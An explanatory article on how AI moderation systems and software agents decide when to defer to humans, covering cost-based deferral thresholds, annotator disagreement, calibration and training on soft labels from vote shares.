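# Calibrating when AI systems defer to people who disagree about correct behaviour

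## When an AI system should act and when it should ask

Many AI systems act on some cases and hand the rest to a person. For example, a content moderation program reads each comment posted under a news story and can leave it up, remove it, or send it to a human moderator. Similarly, a software agent that edits files or sends email can either act or ask first when it is about to do something its user may not want. Both kinds of system need a rule for which cases go to a person, and developers usually tune that rule on labels that people, called annotators, gave to earlier cases.

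Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment that begins "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow" and then bets that its target wins all sorts of people over. One annotator could read this as harassment and another could find it sardonic but not rude, and Dutta and colleagues count both opinions as valid. Should the program leave the comment up, remove it or pass it to a person?

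Such splits are common in Civil Comments, a collection of nearly two million comments for testing classifiers. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. Dutta and colleagues measured agreement on the toxicity labels with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and got 0.136. They then gave 50 comments, picked to cover different levels of disagreement, to ten annotators experienced with subjective material. The six with the most experience reached 0.27 and the other four reached 0.40, so experience does not eliminate the disagreement.

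Large platforms run systems of this kind. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a review team. By March 2026 the company was testing more advanced AI for enforcement, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says people will still make the most nuanced and high-stakes decisions. Turning predictions into actions requires a cut-off that sorts the posts.

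### Deferring, asking for a fact, refusing

Deferral means handing a decision to a person instead of acting on it. Papers on moderation call this escalation. Deferral is easy to confuse with asking a question, because an agent usually defers by asking one.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents should check with their users, distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. It allows four responses: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. If a folder holds two reports with the same name and the agent asks which one the user meant, it lacks a fact. An agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file could know everything about the file and still lack permission, so it defers by passing the decision to the user. Requesting a fact is not deferral, because an agent that seeks clarification keeps control of the decision (Lin,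 Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*).

The difference matters in practice because an agent can sometimes find a missing fact by searching, but it can't get permission that way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search or ask a person, who answers at most one question per period. Once the agent has finished all its other work, its best policy depends on how many searches have already failed. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, wants the assistant to ask clarifying questions where an action is sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent. The user's reply may contain a fact, a go-ahead or both.

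A system that refuses, unlike one that defers, does not pass the decision to anyone else. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, bases refusal on three checks: whether the query has an answer, whether the model is confident in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. Complete failure on any one check is enough for a full refusal, so low confidence can lead to refusal as well as to deferral. On a site that publishes comments before moderating them, a moderation program has no neutral way to refuse, because a comment it declines to rule on stays up, and leaving it up is one of the three actions the program was choosing between.

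Some sarcastic comments would become clear with one more fact, such as whether the two commenters are old friends. But annotators with the same text and guidelines can still disagree, and then someone has to decide, because there is no further information to request.

### The cost rule

Human review takes time and money, so a system that defers every decision is useless, but one that never defers will cause harm through its mistakes. The choice between acting and asking should therefore depend on how the likely harm from a mistake compares with the time and money a review would take.

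Let p be the probability that a comment is harmful. Write C_fn for the cost of leaving a harmful comment up (a false negative), C_fp for the cost of removing a harmless one (a false positive), and C_h for the cost of having a human decide. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, a study of automatic moderation on 142,658 of the Civil Comments, assigns the three actions these expected costs:

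- leave: C_fn × p
- remove: C_fp × (1 − p)
- defer: C_h

The system should take the action with the lowest expected loss. As p rises, the expected loss from leaving rises, the expected loss from removing falls, and the loss from deferring stays the same. Leaving is better than deferring when C_fn × p < C_h, which means p < C_h / C_fn. Removing is better than deferring when C_fp × (1 − p) < C_h, which means p > 1 − C_h / C_fp. If p falls between these bounds, the system should defer.

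In Yadav's main example, C_fn = 5, C_fp = 1 and C_h = 0.5, so leaving up a harmful comment is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, and a review is half as bad as a wrongful removal. The lower bound is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 and the upper bound is 1 − 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

| p | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Cost of deferring | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | leave |
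| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | defer |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | defer |
| 0.55 | 2.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 | remove |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | remove |

The range of p in which the system defers is centred below 0.5, the point where it is least sure which label is right. The system asks a person to review a comment with p = 0.15, which is probably harmless, but removes one with p = 0.55 without asking, even though that decision is close to a coin toss. This asymmetry reflects how bad the platform considers each possible outcome, and someone who minded wrongful removals more would want different bounds.

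Without the option to defer, the system would need only one cut-off, p = 1/6 (about 0.167), where 5p = 1 − p. At that point either action has an expected cost of 5/6, the highest the system can face if it always picks the action with the lower expected cost. A review that costs more than about 0.83 is therefore never worthwhile. In general, deferral can reduce the expected cost only if C_h is less than C_fn × C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp).

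The idea is much older than automatic moderation. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the study of classifiers that may abstain to two 1970 papers, one by Chow and one by Hellman. The optimal rule is known as Chow's rule. In Lin and colleagues' version, the penalty is 1 for an error and λ for abstaining, where λ is from 0 to one half. The classifier should answer only if its most probable label has a probability of at least 1 − λ.

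Chow's rule for two labels is the moderation rule with C_fn = C_fp = 1 and C_h = λ, so the system defers when p lies between λ and 1 − λ. λ is capped at one half because choosing the more likely label has an expected loss of at most one half, and a larger λ would never justify deferring. With λ = 0.1, the classifier answers when it is at least 90% sure. This threshold depends only on the penalties, so it is the same for a good model and a poor one. Chow's rule treats a rejection as a missing answer with a fixed penalty, whereas in deferral a person then supplies the answer.

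The flat C_h seems too simple once we consider that person. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) explicitly assume that moderators label every comment correctly but can review only a fixed share of them. The accuracy of the combined system is the model's accuracy plus that share times the fraction of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. If a model is right on 90% of comments and moderators review a tenth of the total, of which the model would have got 30% wrong, the combined accuracy is 93%.

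A second approach, known as learning to defer, also counts the person's mistakes. Lin and colleagues define the loss from deferring as the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Suppose moderators' mistakes add an average loss of 0.2 per comment to the 0.5 for their time. The loss from deferring rises to 0.7, and the band in which the system defers shrinks from 0.1–0.5 to 0.14–0.30. Yadav assumes less than either approach. In Yadav's account, the human decision is authoritative and shifts responsibility for the outcome, but it need not recover an objective truth about the comment, because a contested comment may not have one. This seems the safest assumption for the zinger, where it is hard to see what an oracle would be right about.

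### Votes, labels and calibration

The cost rule needs a value for p, which can be estimated from annotators' votes. Suppose ten annotators read the zinger and four call it toxic. The majority label, the label most of them chose, is "not toxic". The annotator distribution is the share of a stated population that would give each label, and the ten votes are a sample from it. If the sample is random, the estimate of 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The true share could easily be 55%, in which case the system would remove the comment under Yadav's costs instead of deferring. The population must be stated because groups differ. Dutta and colleagues cite earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ annotators found Civil Comments more toxic than a control group did.

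A majority label discards the vote count, so a vote of six to four produces the same label as a vote of ten to none. A soft label would keep each option's share of the votes. In Pochampally's benchmark, three annotators produced a majority label for 149 of 156 scenarios, and 70 of those labels rest on a vote of two to one. Pochampally therefore treats the labels as an informed reference point, not as ground truth. More annotators would settle some of these splits. A case is contested when competent annotators give different labels and further votes would not bring agreement.

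A new comment has no votes yet, so a model has to estimate p, and the rule is only as good as that estimate. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its predictions agree with the reference label, which is the label the test counts as correct. Suppose a classifier labels ten comments toxic with a confidence of 0.9 each. It is calibrated on that group if the reference label is "toxic" for nine of them. If the reference label is "toxic" for only seven, the gap between confidence and agreement is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

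Expected calibration error is the usual summary of such gaps. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. In a test set of 100 comments, the bin of ten with the gap of 0.2 adds 10/100 × 0.2 = 0.02 to the total.

Good calibration alone does not make a model useful for deferral. Lin and colleagues note that a model which gives every case the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, if that confidence equals the overall rate. For example, 9.6% of the Wikipedia discussion comments that Kivlichan and colleagues use are toxic, so a model that gave p = 0.096 to every comment would be perfectly calibrated. Under Yadav's penalties, leaving any comment up would then have an expected penalty of 0.48, slightly less than the penalty for a review, so the system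 would leave every comment up without review.

Poor calibration can also lead a system to act when it should ask. Yadav compared the scores of a cheap commercial classifier, anonymised as System One, with annotators' vote shares. When the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 0.97, on average only 49% of annotators had called the comment toxic. Removing a comment has an expected loss of 0.03 if that probability is 0.97, but 0.51 if it is 0.49. The second figure is slightly higher than the loss from a review, so the comment should go to a person. The classifier gave 0.96 to one sarcastic reply, which accuses another commenter of blaming 49 dead victims, but only 30% of annotators had flagged it. Based on the annotators' figure, the expected loss from removing it is 0.70.

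Conformal prediction needs labelled calibration cases, which it uses to produce a set of possible labels for each new case. Its coverage guarantee is that this set contains the reference label with at least a chosen probability, say 90%, averaged over cases. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, turn this into a deferral rule in which the system acts if the set contains exactly one label and otherwise hands the case to a person.

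### Four meanings of "correct"

Human labels either supply p or train the model that does, and they are also used to judge whether a prediction was correct. If the system labels the zinger with four votes out of ten "not toxic" and leaves it up, was that correct?

If 60% of annotators judge an action correct, it is correct by the majority's judgement, and correct with probability 0.6 by the judgement of a randomly drawn annotator. Yadav relies on the second reading when treating the vote share as the probability of harm, but cautions that an even split means the population's values are contested, not that the action has a 50% chance of being objectively wrong.

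The reference could also be one particular user, such as the person the sarcasm was aimed at or, for a software agent, the owner of the files. That person may have a definite answer, and the average of other people's answers is then only a guess at it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) expresses this contrast statistically. In its basic model, every item has one true label, which each annotator reports with some error. An extension lets the true label differ between annotators, so two people can disagree without either being mistaken.

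The last candidate is the judgement people would reach about this sort of sarcasm after hearing one another's reasons, or the ruling a policy team would make if asked. Nobody has yet given this considered judgement, so no calibration set contains it. The moderator who receives the deferred comment may be the first to supply it, or may only add an eleventh individual opinion.

A developer who reports that a system is correct in 90% of the cases it handles alone could mean any of these four things by "correct". The four differ on contested cases, which are often the ones the deferral rule is meant to catch. Which meaning does the 90% refer to, and would the figure hold under another?

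## Why annotators disagree: error, ambiguity and conflicting values

If four of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the split can have several causes. Some of the four may have misread the comment. They may have guessed differently from the other six about who wrote it, or defined "toxic" more broadly. Or all ten may understand the comment the same way but disagree about how people should treat each other. The cost rule gives the same answer in every case because it uses only the 40% figure. The remedies differ, though, and a conflict of values may have none that satisfies everyone.

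### Four sources and what would remove them

Careless work produces many slips, which are labels the annotator would withdraw on a second look. When context is missing, annotators guess differently, and more information would correct this. When instructions are vague, each annotator decides what a category covers, so a clearer rule should help. Annotators with different values can read carefully, know the same facts and follow the same instructions, and still give different labels. Reaching a single answer then requires choosing between their values.

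Reclaimed slurs are a hard test for this scheme. Members of a group targeted by a slur sometimes use it among themselves as a friendly word. Suppose someone greets a friend that way in a public comment, and some annotators label the comment toxic.

| Source | Why an annotator might call the comment toxic | What would remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or careless work | Saw the slur and skipped the rest | A second look |
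| Missing context | Assumed that the writer was an outsider | Facts about the writer and the friend |
| Vague instructions | The guidelines call slurs toxic and don't mention reclaimed ones | A clearer rule |
| Differing values | Knows all of this and thinks nobody should use the word in public | Only a choice between the two views |

The middle two rows can also involve conflicting values. Facts about the writer settle the matter only if annotators agree on which facts count. One may care whether the writer belongs to the group, and another whether strangers from the group will read the comment. A clearer rule clears up a misunderstanding if whoever wrote the guidelines forgot about reclaimed slurs and every annotator would accept an exception on seeing it. If some annotators think the exception is wrong, the rule makes their labels agree without changing their minds. Whoever wrote the rule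 has then chosen between values, and nobody can tell from the labels that a choice was made.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers usually report disagreement as one number for a whole dataset, often Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement that annotators showed with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic", D_o is how often two labels for the same comment differ. D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the labels for all comments would differ.

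Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments and disagree about 20 of them, so D_o = 0.20. Of their 200 labels, 40 are "toxic" and 160 are "not toxic". Two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199), or about 0.32, so alpha is about 0.38.

The 20 splits could all come from a rushed annotator, from sarcasm that is clear only from the rest of the thread, from an undefined word in the guidelines or from opposed views about swearing. Alpha is 0.38 in each case, because it depends only on how often labels differ and how common each label is. If half of the 200 labels were "toxic", the same 20 splits would give an alpha of 0.60. A low value can therefore partly reflect that toxic comments are rare.

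Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that people reason in a circle when they take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. One way out is to ask each annotator the same question more than once. Gruber and colleagues observe that someone can be entirely consistent on a subjective question, whereas ambiguity tends to make even one person's answers vary. Repeating questions should therefore help to distinguish values from ambiguity, although slips would also make answers vary.

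### More votes and more context

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a premise and decide whether a second sentence follows from it (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Few of the items involve politics, so disagreement that persists on them must often come from something other than conflicting values.

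Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 annotators per pair to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true. After they removed unreliable annotators and pairs with too few usable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If annotators were aiming at one right answer and sometimes missing it, their ratings should form a single hump. To check this, they fitted one model with a single hump and another that could have several, and tested both on ten held-out ratings per pair.

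In 20% of the pairs, the ratings had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models differed, the one with extra peaks usually predicted the held-back ratings better. Most pairs had one consensus answer, but in one that did not, the annotators disagreed about whether swatting is necessarily forceful. The second peak is better evidence against random noise than against error. Random slips would not gather in the same place in two samples of annotators, but a mistake that many people make in the same way could, for instance if a third of them overlooked a "not".

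Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether annotators disagreed because they lacked context, and found that disagreement rose as context was added. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 for sentences with a full paragraph as the premise. For example, annotators mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. Once they had read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group moved towards "contradiction" and a smaller group stayed near neutral.

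Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory because long texts also tire people. Their other measure, the gain from allowing several humps in the distribution of judgments, rose from words to sentences but not significantly from sentences to paragraphs. Fatigue may therefore explain some of the increase in variance between sentences and paragraphs. The experiment also added only the text surrounding a sentence, which may not contain the fact that annotators lacked. For example, knowing who wrote the comment with the slur could help even if reading another paragraph of the thread would not.

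Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, tested the effect of collecting more votes per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. They chose 3,113 of these because only three of the original five annotators had agreed on a label. To keep out careless work, they gave every worker an entrance test, hid items with known answers among the real ones, and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of the hidden items right.

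Two of the items show why the number of votes matters. Both original votes were three to two for entailment, but 100 new votes on each settled one item and left the other contested. In the first, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. The new vote was 93 to 7 for neutral. In the second, a person glides along under a huge parachute, and the question is whether the person is falling to safety. The new vote was 50 to 50.

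The majority label changed for 25% of the three-to-two items from one source dataset and 32% of those from the other. These were the closest votes, and the changes amount to only about 4% and 5% of the full development sets. For a sample of items, Nie and colleagues also collected 100 votes from a separate group of workers. They compared the two groups' vote shares using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical shares and at most 1. The average distance was between 0.04 and 0.07, so the shares were largely reproducible.

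*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses ChaosNLI to test how closely a model's probabilities match human votes. The older studies show that some disagreements persist when more people vote, but they provide less evidence about why people disagree.

### Who the annotators are

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compared annotators' toxicity ratings with their beliefs. In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questionnaires on topics such as free speech and race. Ratings of posts hostile to Black people were most strongly linked to scores on a scale of racist beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on the scale tended to find these posts less racist (r = −0.57), and the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. The link also appeared in a second study, in which 173 annotators rated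 571 posts.

Race itself mattered much less. On a scale up to 5, Black annotators rated the hostile posts 3.85 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by 88%. Sap and colleagues also expected white annotators to find posts in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans, more offensive than Black annotators did, but they found no significant difference.

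These numbers support the common objection to demographic explanations that differences between groups are often much smaller than differences between individuals. Knowing an annotator's race would hardly help predict their vote on these posts. Beliefs predict votes better, but even scores on the racist beliefs scale leave two thirds of the variation unexplained.

The second study included posts with a reclaimed slur. Annotators who were more conservative rated posts in African American English as more racist in general, and this association was about twice as strong for posts with the slur (a coefficient of 0.47 instead of 0.21). This fits two rows of the table above. Conservative annotators may have lacked context and imagined a different kind of speaker, or they may object to the word whoever uses it. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to tell annotators who the speaker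 is and check whether the gap closes.

DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) is a richer resource for comparing groups. Large and varied groups of people checked its chatbot conversations for safety. In its smaller part, 123 Americans all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers. Differences between groups therefore can't come from some groups having received harder conversations. Which ethnic group agreed most within itself depended on the measure. Latine annotators ranked first on inter-rater reliability, but white annotators ranked first on the share of people who chose the most popular answer. Such measures can diverge because a coefficient like alpha, unlike a simple share, allows for agreement by chance.

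Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 annotators for poor work, on grounds that included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Most people who give every conversation the same label are probably careless, but someone who sincerely found every conversation safe would do the same, so removing annotators on this ground can discard a real opinion along with the errors.

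*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) predicts a label from the text, the annotator's group and the group that the text targets, and allows for disagreement within groups as well as between them. It mentions the phrase "quite good", whose meaning depends on whether the speaker is British or American, which an annotator may not know. If British and American annotators disagree about the phrase, one group probably doesn't know how the speaker uses it, and a note about the speaker would help. Differences between groups therefore don't always reflect different values.

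### The border between offensive and hateful

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set they disagreed about 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that people have different thresholds for hate.

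The concentration alone is weak evidence for that, because the labels form a scale from normal through offensive to hateful, and random error on any such scale would also put most disagreements between neighbouring labels.

A better argument comes from the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of annotators on these 405 posts, Muhumuza and colleagues divided the number of words that both had highlighted by the number that either had. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, which is not a significant difference. People who disagreed about the label therefore relied on the same words about as often as people who agreed, which is hard to explain if the disagreement came mainly from inattentive reading.

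But it doesn't show that values are the cause. Two people can highlight the same insult and give different labels because nobody told them where hate speech begins. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post, and no information about who they were, they can't separate differing thresholds from noise. They suggest replacing the labels "hate speech" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm, and predict that this would reduce disagreement. If it did, that would mean the categories had caused much of the disagreement. But a platform that removes hate speech would still need a cut-off on the new scale, and people would probably disagree about where to put it.

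### Telling error from real variation

Asking annotators about their own labels can reveal slips, as in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). Four people labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own reason.

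By that standard, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one error. The four annotators were three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, or a similar mix of trained people, rather than hurried crowdworkers. This is good support for the view that much disagreement is noise, even on items that Nie and colleagues had picked because people disagreed about them. But removing the errors reduced the average number of different labels per item only from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of variation remained.

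Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the labels that annotators had withdrawn. It reached 0.69 when the team kept only labels whose reasons at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The method itself partly explains that last figure, since removing labels that other annotators reject is likely to raise agreement whether or not those labels were mistakes.

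One item shows how the method can fail. In the premise, newspaper preprints might be priced "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the question is whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives a price in cents, but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three annotators thought it made sense. Whether the label counts as an error therefore depends on who judges it. The first annotator had also just seen everyone else's reasons, and may have changed their mind rather than noticed a mistake.

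The procedure is also slow, taking each annotator about 26 hours for the first round and 15 for the second. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to automate the search for errors, scoring each method by how well it ranked the real errors at the top of a list, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-4, the best single model tested, scored 31, compared with 15 for a random order and 47 for counting how many other annotators had approved a label. Models have improved greatly since then, but most datasets contain neither written reasons nor a second round. Without them, it is hard to know how many of the two-to-one votes in DelegationBench, for example, were errors.

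Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data with a statistical model that splits the variation in labels into four parts: the difficulty of the item, each annotator's stable tendencies (such as strictness), passing lapses, and each annotator's own interpretation of the item. Lapses correspond to slips, but the other three parts do not match the remaining sources of disagreement one to one. For instance, vague instructions could appear as difficulty if they make everyone hesitate, or as interpretation if each person reads them differently.

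Whether error rates vary more between items or between annotators depends on which label the analysis counts as correct. When the correct label is the one with the most support from all four annotators, error rates vary more between items, which suggests that some questions are harder than others. The standard deviations are 0.74 for items and 0.30 for annotators on the model's log-odds scale. When the reference is each annotator's own later judgement, error rates vary more between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators.

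On ambiguous items, the odds of an annotator departing from the consensus were nine times as high, but annotators were less likely to withdraw their own labels. The ninefold figure needs some caution because Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it, so they are using one measure of disagreement to predict another.

The data also limit what the model can separate. Four people are very few for estimating how much people differ. Measuring lapses requires repeated trials, but the two "trials" Chew and colleagues used are two ways of scoring a single annotation, so nobody labelled an item twice under the same conditions. They found that certain pairs of annotators tend to accept each other's reasons. They point out that this could mean the two share a legitimate outlook, or only that they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.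 A statistical pattern can show that disagreement isn't random, but someone still has to judge whether both sides have a good case.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

The amount of disagreement in a dataset also depends on whether its makers asked annotators for their own views (descriptive annotation) or asked them to apply a written rule and set their own views aside (prescriptive annotation). Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount a similar argument among language inference researchers in the 2000s. One side wanted a precise definition of which inferences count, and the other wanted tasks that feel natural to untrained people.

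Sap and colleagues used the descriptive style. They accept that detailed definitions, which many hate speech datasets use, could reduce the variation they found. This is a strong point in favour of written rules, because revising a guideline is often far cheaper than collecting 100 votes per item. But they also cite earlier work in which annotators disagreed widely despite having a definition, and evidence that some datasets with detailed definitions are still biased against African American English. Alpha will be high even when the labels are wrong if all annotators misapply a rule in the same way.

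A split vote means different things under the two styles. Under a prescriptive scheme, it suggests that an annotator made a mistake, that a fact was missing or that the rule is unclear, and the team can try to fix each of these. Under a descriptive scheme, part of the split may be what the team wanted to measure. Civil Comments falls between the two. Its definition of toxicity gives annotators a rule but leaves them to judge what is rude and who would want to leave the conversation. If four out of ten annotators vote "toxic", they may have misapplied the definition, or they may be people who would have left the conversation.

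## Soft labels: keeping the votes instead of the winner

Training on soft labels means using the vote shares as the target. For a comment that seven out of ten annotators called toxic, the target is 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". The classifier can stay as it is, because it already gives each label a probability. The change is in the loss, the penalty that training minimizes.

### The loss on a 70/30 comment

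Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For one comment, the loss is

L = −Σ p_k ln q_k

where p_k is the target for label k, q_k is the probability the model gives that label, and the sum runs over all labels. A majority label sets the target to 1 for the winner and 0 for everything else, which is known as a one-hot label. If q is the model's probability of "toxic", the loss is then −ln q, which keeps falling as q rises towards 1. The soft label gives

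L = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

so a model that all but rules out "not toxic" pays heavily for the three votes against it.

| Model's probability of "toxic" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.639 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at q = 0.7. Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, which gives q = 0.7. The loss falls as q increases to that point and rises after it.

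The same holds for any number of labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as the entropy of the votes plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the votes to the model's prediction. Entropy measures how evenly the votes are spread, and training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero if the prediction matches the vote shares and positive otherwise. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and predicting a probability of 0.9 adds 0.154 to the loss.

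Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, is also strictly proper, but the absolute difference is not. Suppose 70% of votes are "toxic" and a model predicts "toxic" with probability q. If the penalty is 1 − q for each "toxic" vote and q for each "not toxic" vote, the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so a model trained that way would learn to predict the majority label with complete certainty.

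### Four ways to train on the votes

Developers can use the same ten votes in several ways.

| Method | What the model learns from | What it predicts | Needs to know who cast each vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | One target of 70/30 | The split | No |
| Repeated single annotations | Seven "toxic" labels and three "not toxic" labels for the same comment | The split | No |
| One output per annotator | Each annotator's own label | Each annotator's vote | Yes |
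| Annotator or group as an input | The comment together with who is judging it | The vote of a given person or group | Yes |

Training on repeated single annotations leads to the same target as training on vote shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves this by comparing how each moves the model's score for a label. If q is the model's probability that a comment is toxic, a single "toxic" vote pushes the score up by 1 − q, and a "not toxic" vote pushes it down by q. Suppose q is 0.9 and seven of ten annotators vote "toxic". Seven votes push the score up by 0.1 each and three push it down by 0.9 each, an average of 0.2 down. The soft label produces the same push in one step, because it moves the score by the gap between q and the vote share of 0.7. Single votes only add noise, and they add the most where annotators disagree most.

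Both methods ignore who voted. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels can therefore contradict each other. If three strict annotators get one comment and three lenient annotators get a very similar one, the first is labelled hate speech and the second isn't. To fix this, the paper tests a model that reads the text once and has a separate output for each annotator, trained only on the comments that person labelled. On seven subjective tasks, this model did as well as the baseline models or better.

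However, the number of outputs grows with the number of annotators, and an annotator who labelled 40 comments provides little data for training their output. One compromise is to group annotators who tend to agree and model each group. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that this worked better than either majority labels or a model for every annotator. Another is to represent each annotator by a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding, and feed it to one shared model along with the text. Annotators with similar labelling habits then get similar embeddings, so labels from one improve the predictions for the other.

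In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed more than 110 works and found that the most successful models share information between annotators in some such way while still letting them differ. A model can also take a demographic group as input, which lets it make predictions for people who never labelled anything. But Xu and Jurgens warn that you can't tell from a group's average how a given member will vote, which is in line with what Sap and colleagues found.

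### What the votes add

The common test bed for soft labels comes from image recognition. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 online workers to sort 10,000 tiny, blurry pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories such as cat, dog and ship. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per picture. Averaged over eight network designs, training on the vote shares instead of the original labels raised accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5%. On pictures of less typical animals and vehicles, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The predicted probabilities improved more than the accuracy did, with cross-entropy falling by 29% on the first set of pictures and 38% on the second.

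Part of such a gain may come from correcting wrong labels rather than from recording disagreement. Fifty new votes will fix some labels that were wrong, so a model trained on the new majority labels might do just as well. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects using pictures of handwritten digits and a set of deliberately ambiguous synthetic ones. They collected about six annotations per picture, then trained the same networks on the old labels, the new majority labels and soft labels.

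The new votes changed the majority label for about a third of the synthetic digits. On digits where the annotators were unanimous, correcting the labels improved the accuracy of LeNet, the most capable of the three networks, by 14.8 percentage points, and soft labels added another 4.0. Where annotators disagreed, each step added 4.4 points. On these disputed digits, soft labels improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy, cutting the KL divergence from the human votes from 0.905 to 0.479. This improvement is more useful for a deferral rule, which needs a good estimate of p as well as the right winner.

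A cheaper alternative is label smoothing, which takes some probability from the winning label and spreads it evenly across all labels. With a smoothing of 0.3 and two labels, every majority-toxic comment gets a target of 85% toxic and 15% non-toxic, whether the vote was ten to none or six to four. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) compared label smoothing with real votes on ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 votes per item.

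| Training target | KL divergence from the votes (lower is better) | Correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Label smoothing, best setting for each measure | 0.175 | 0.489 |
| Soft label | 0.136 | 0.643 |

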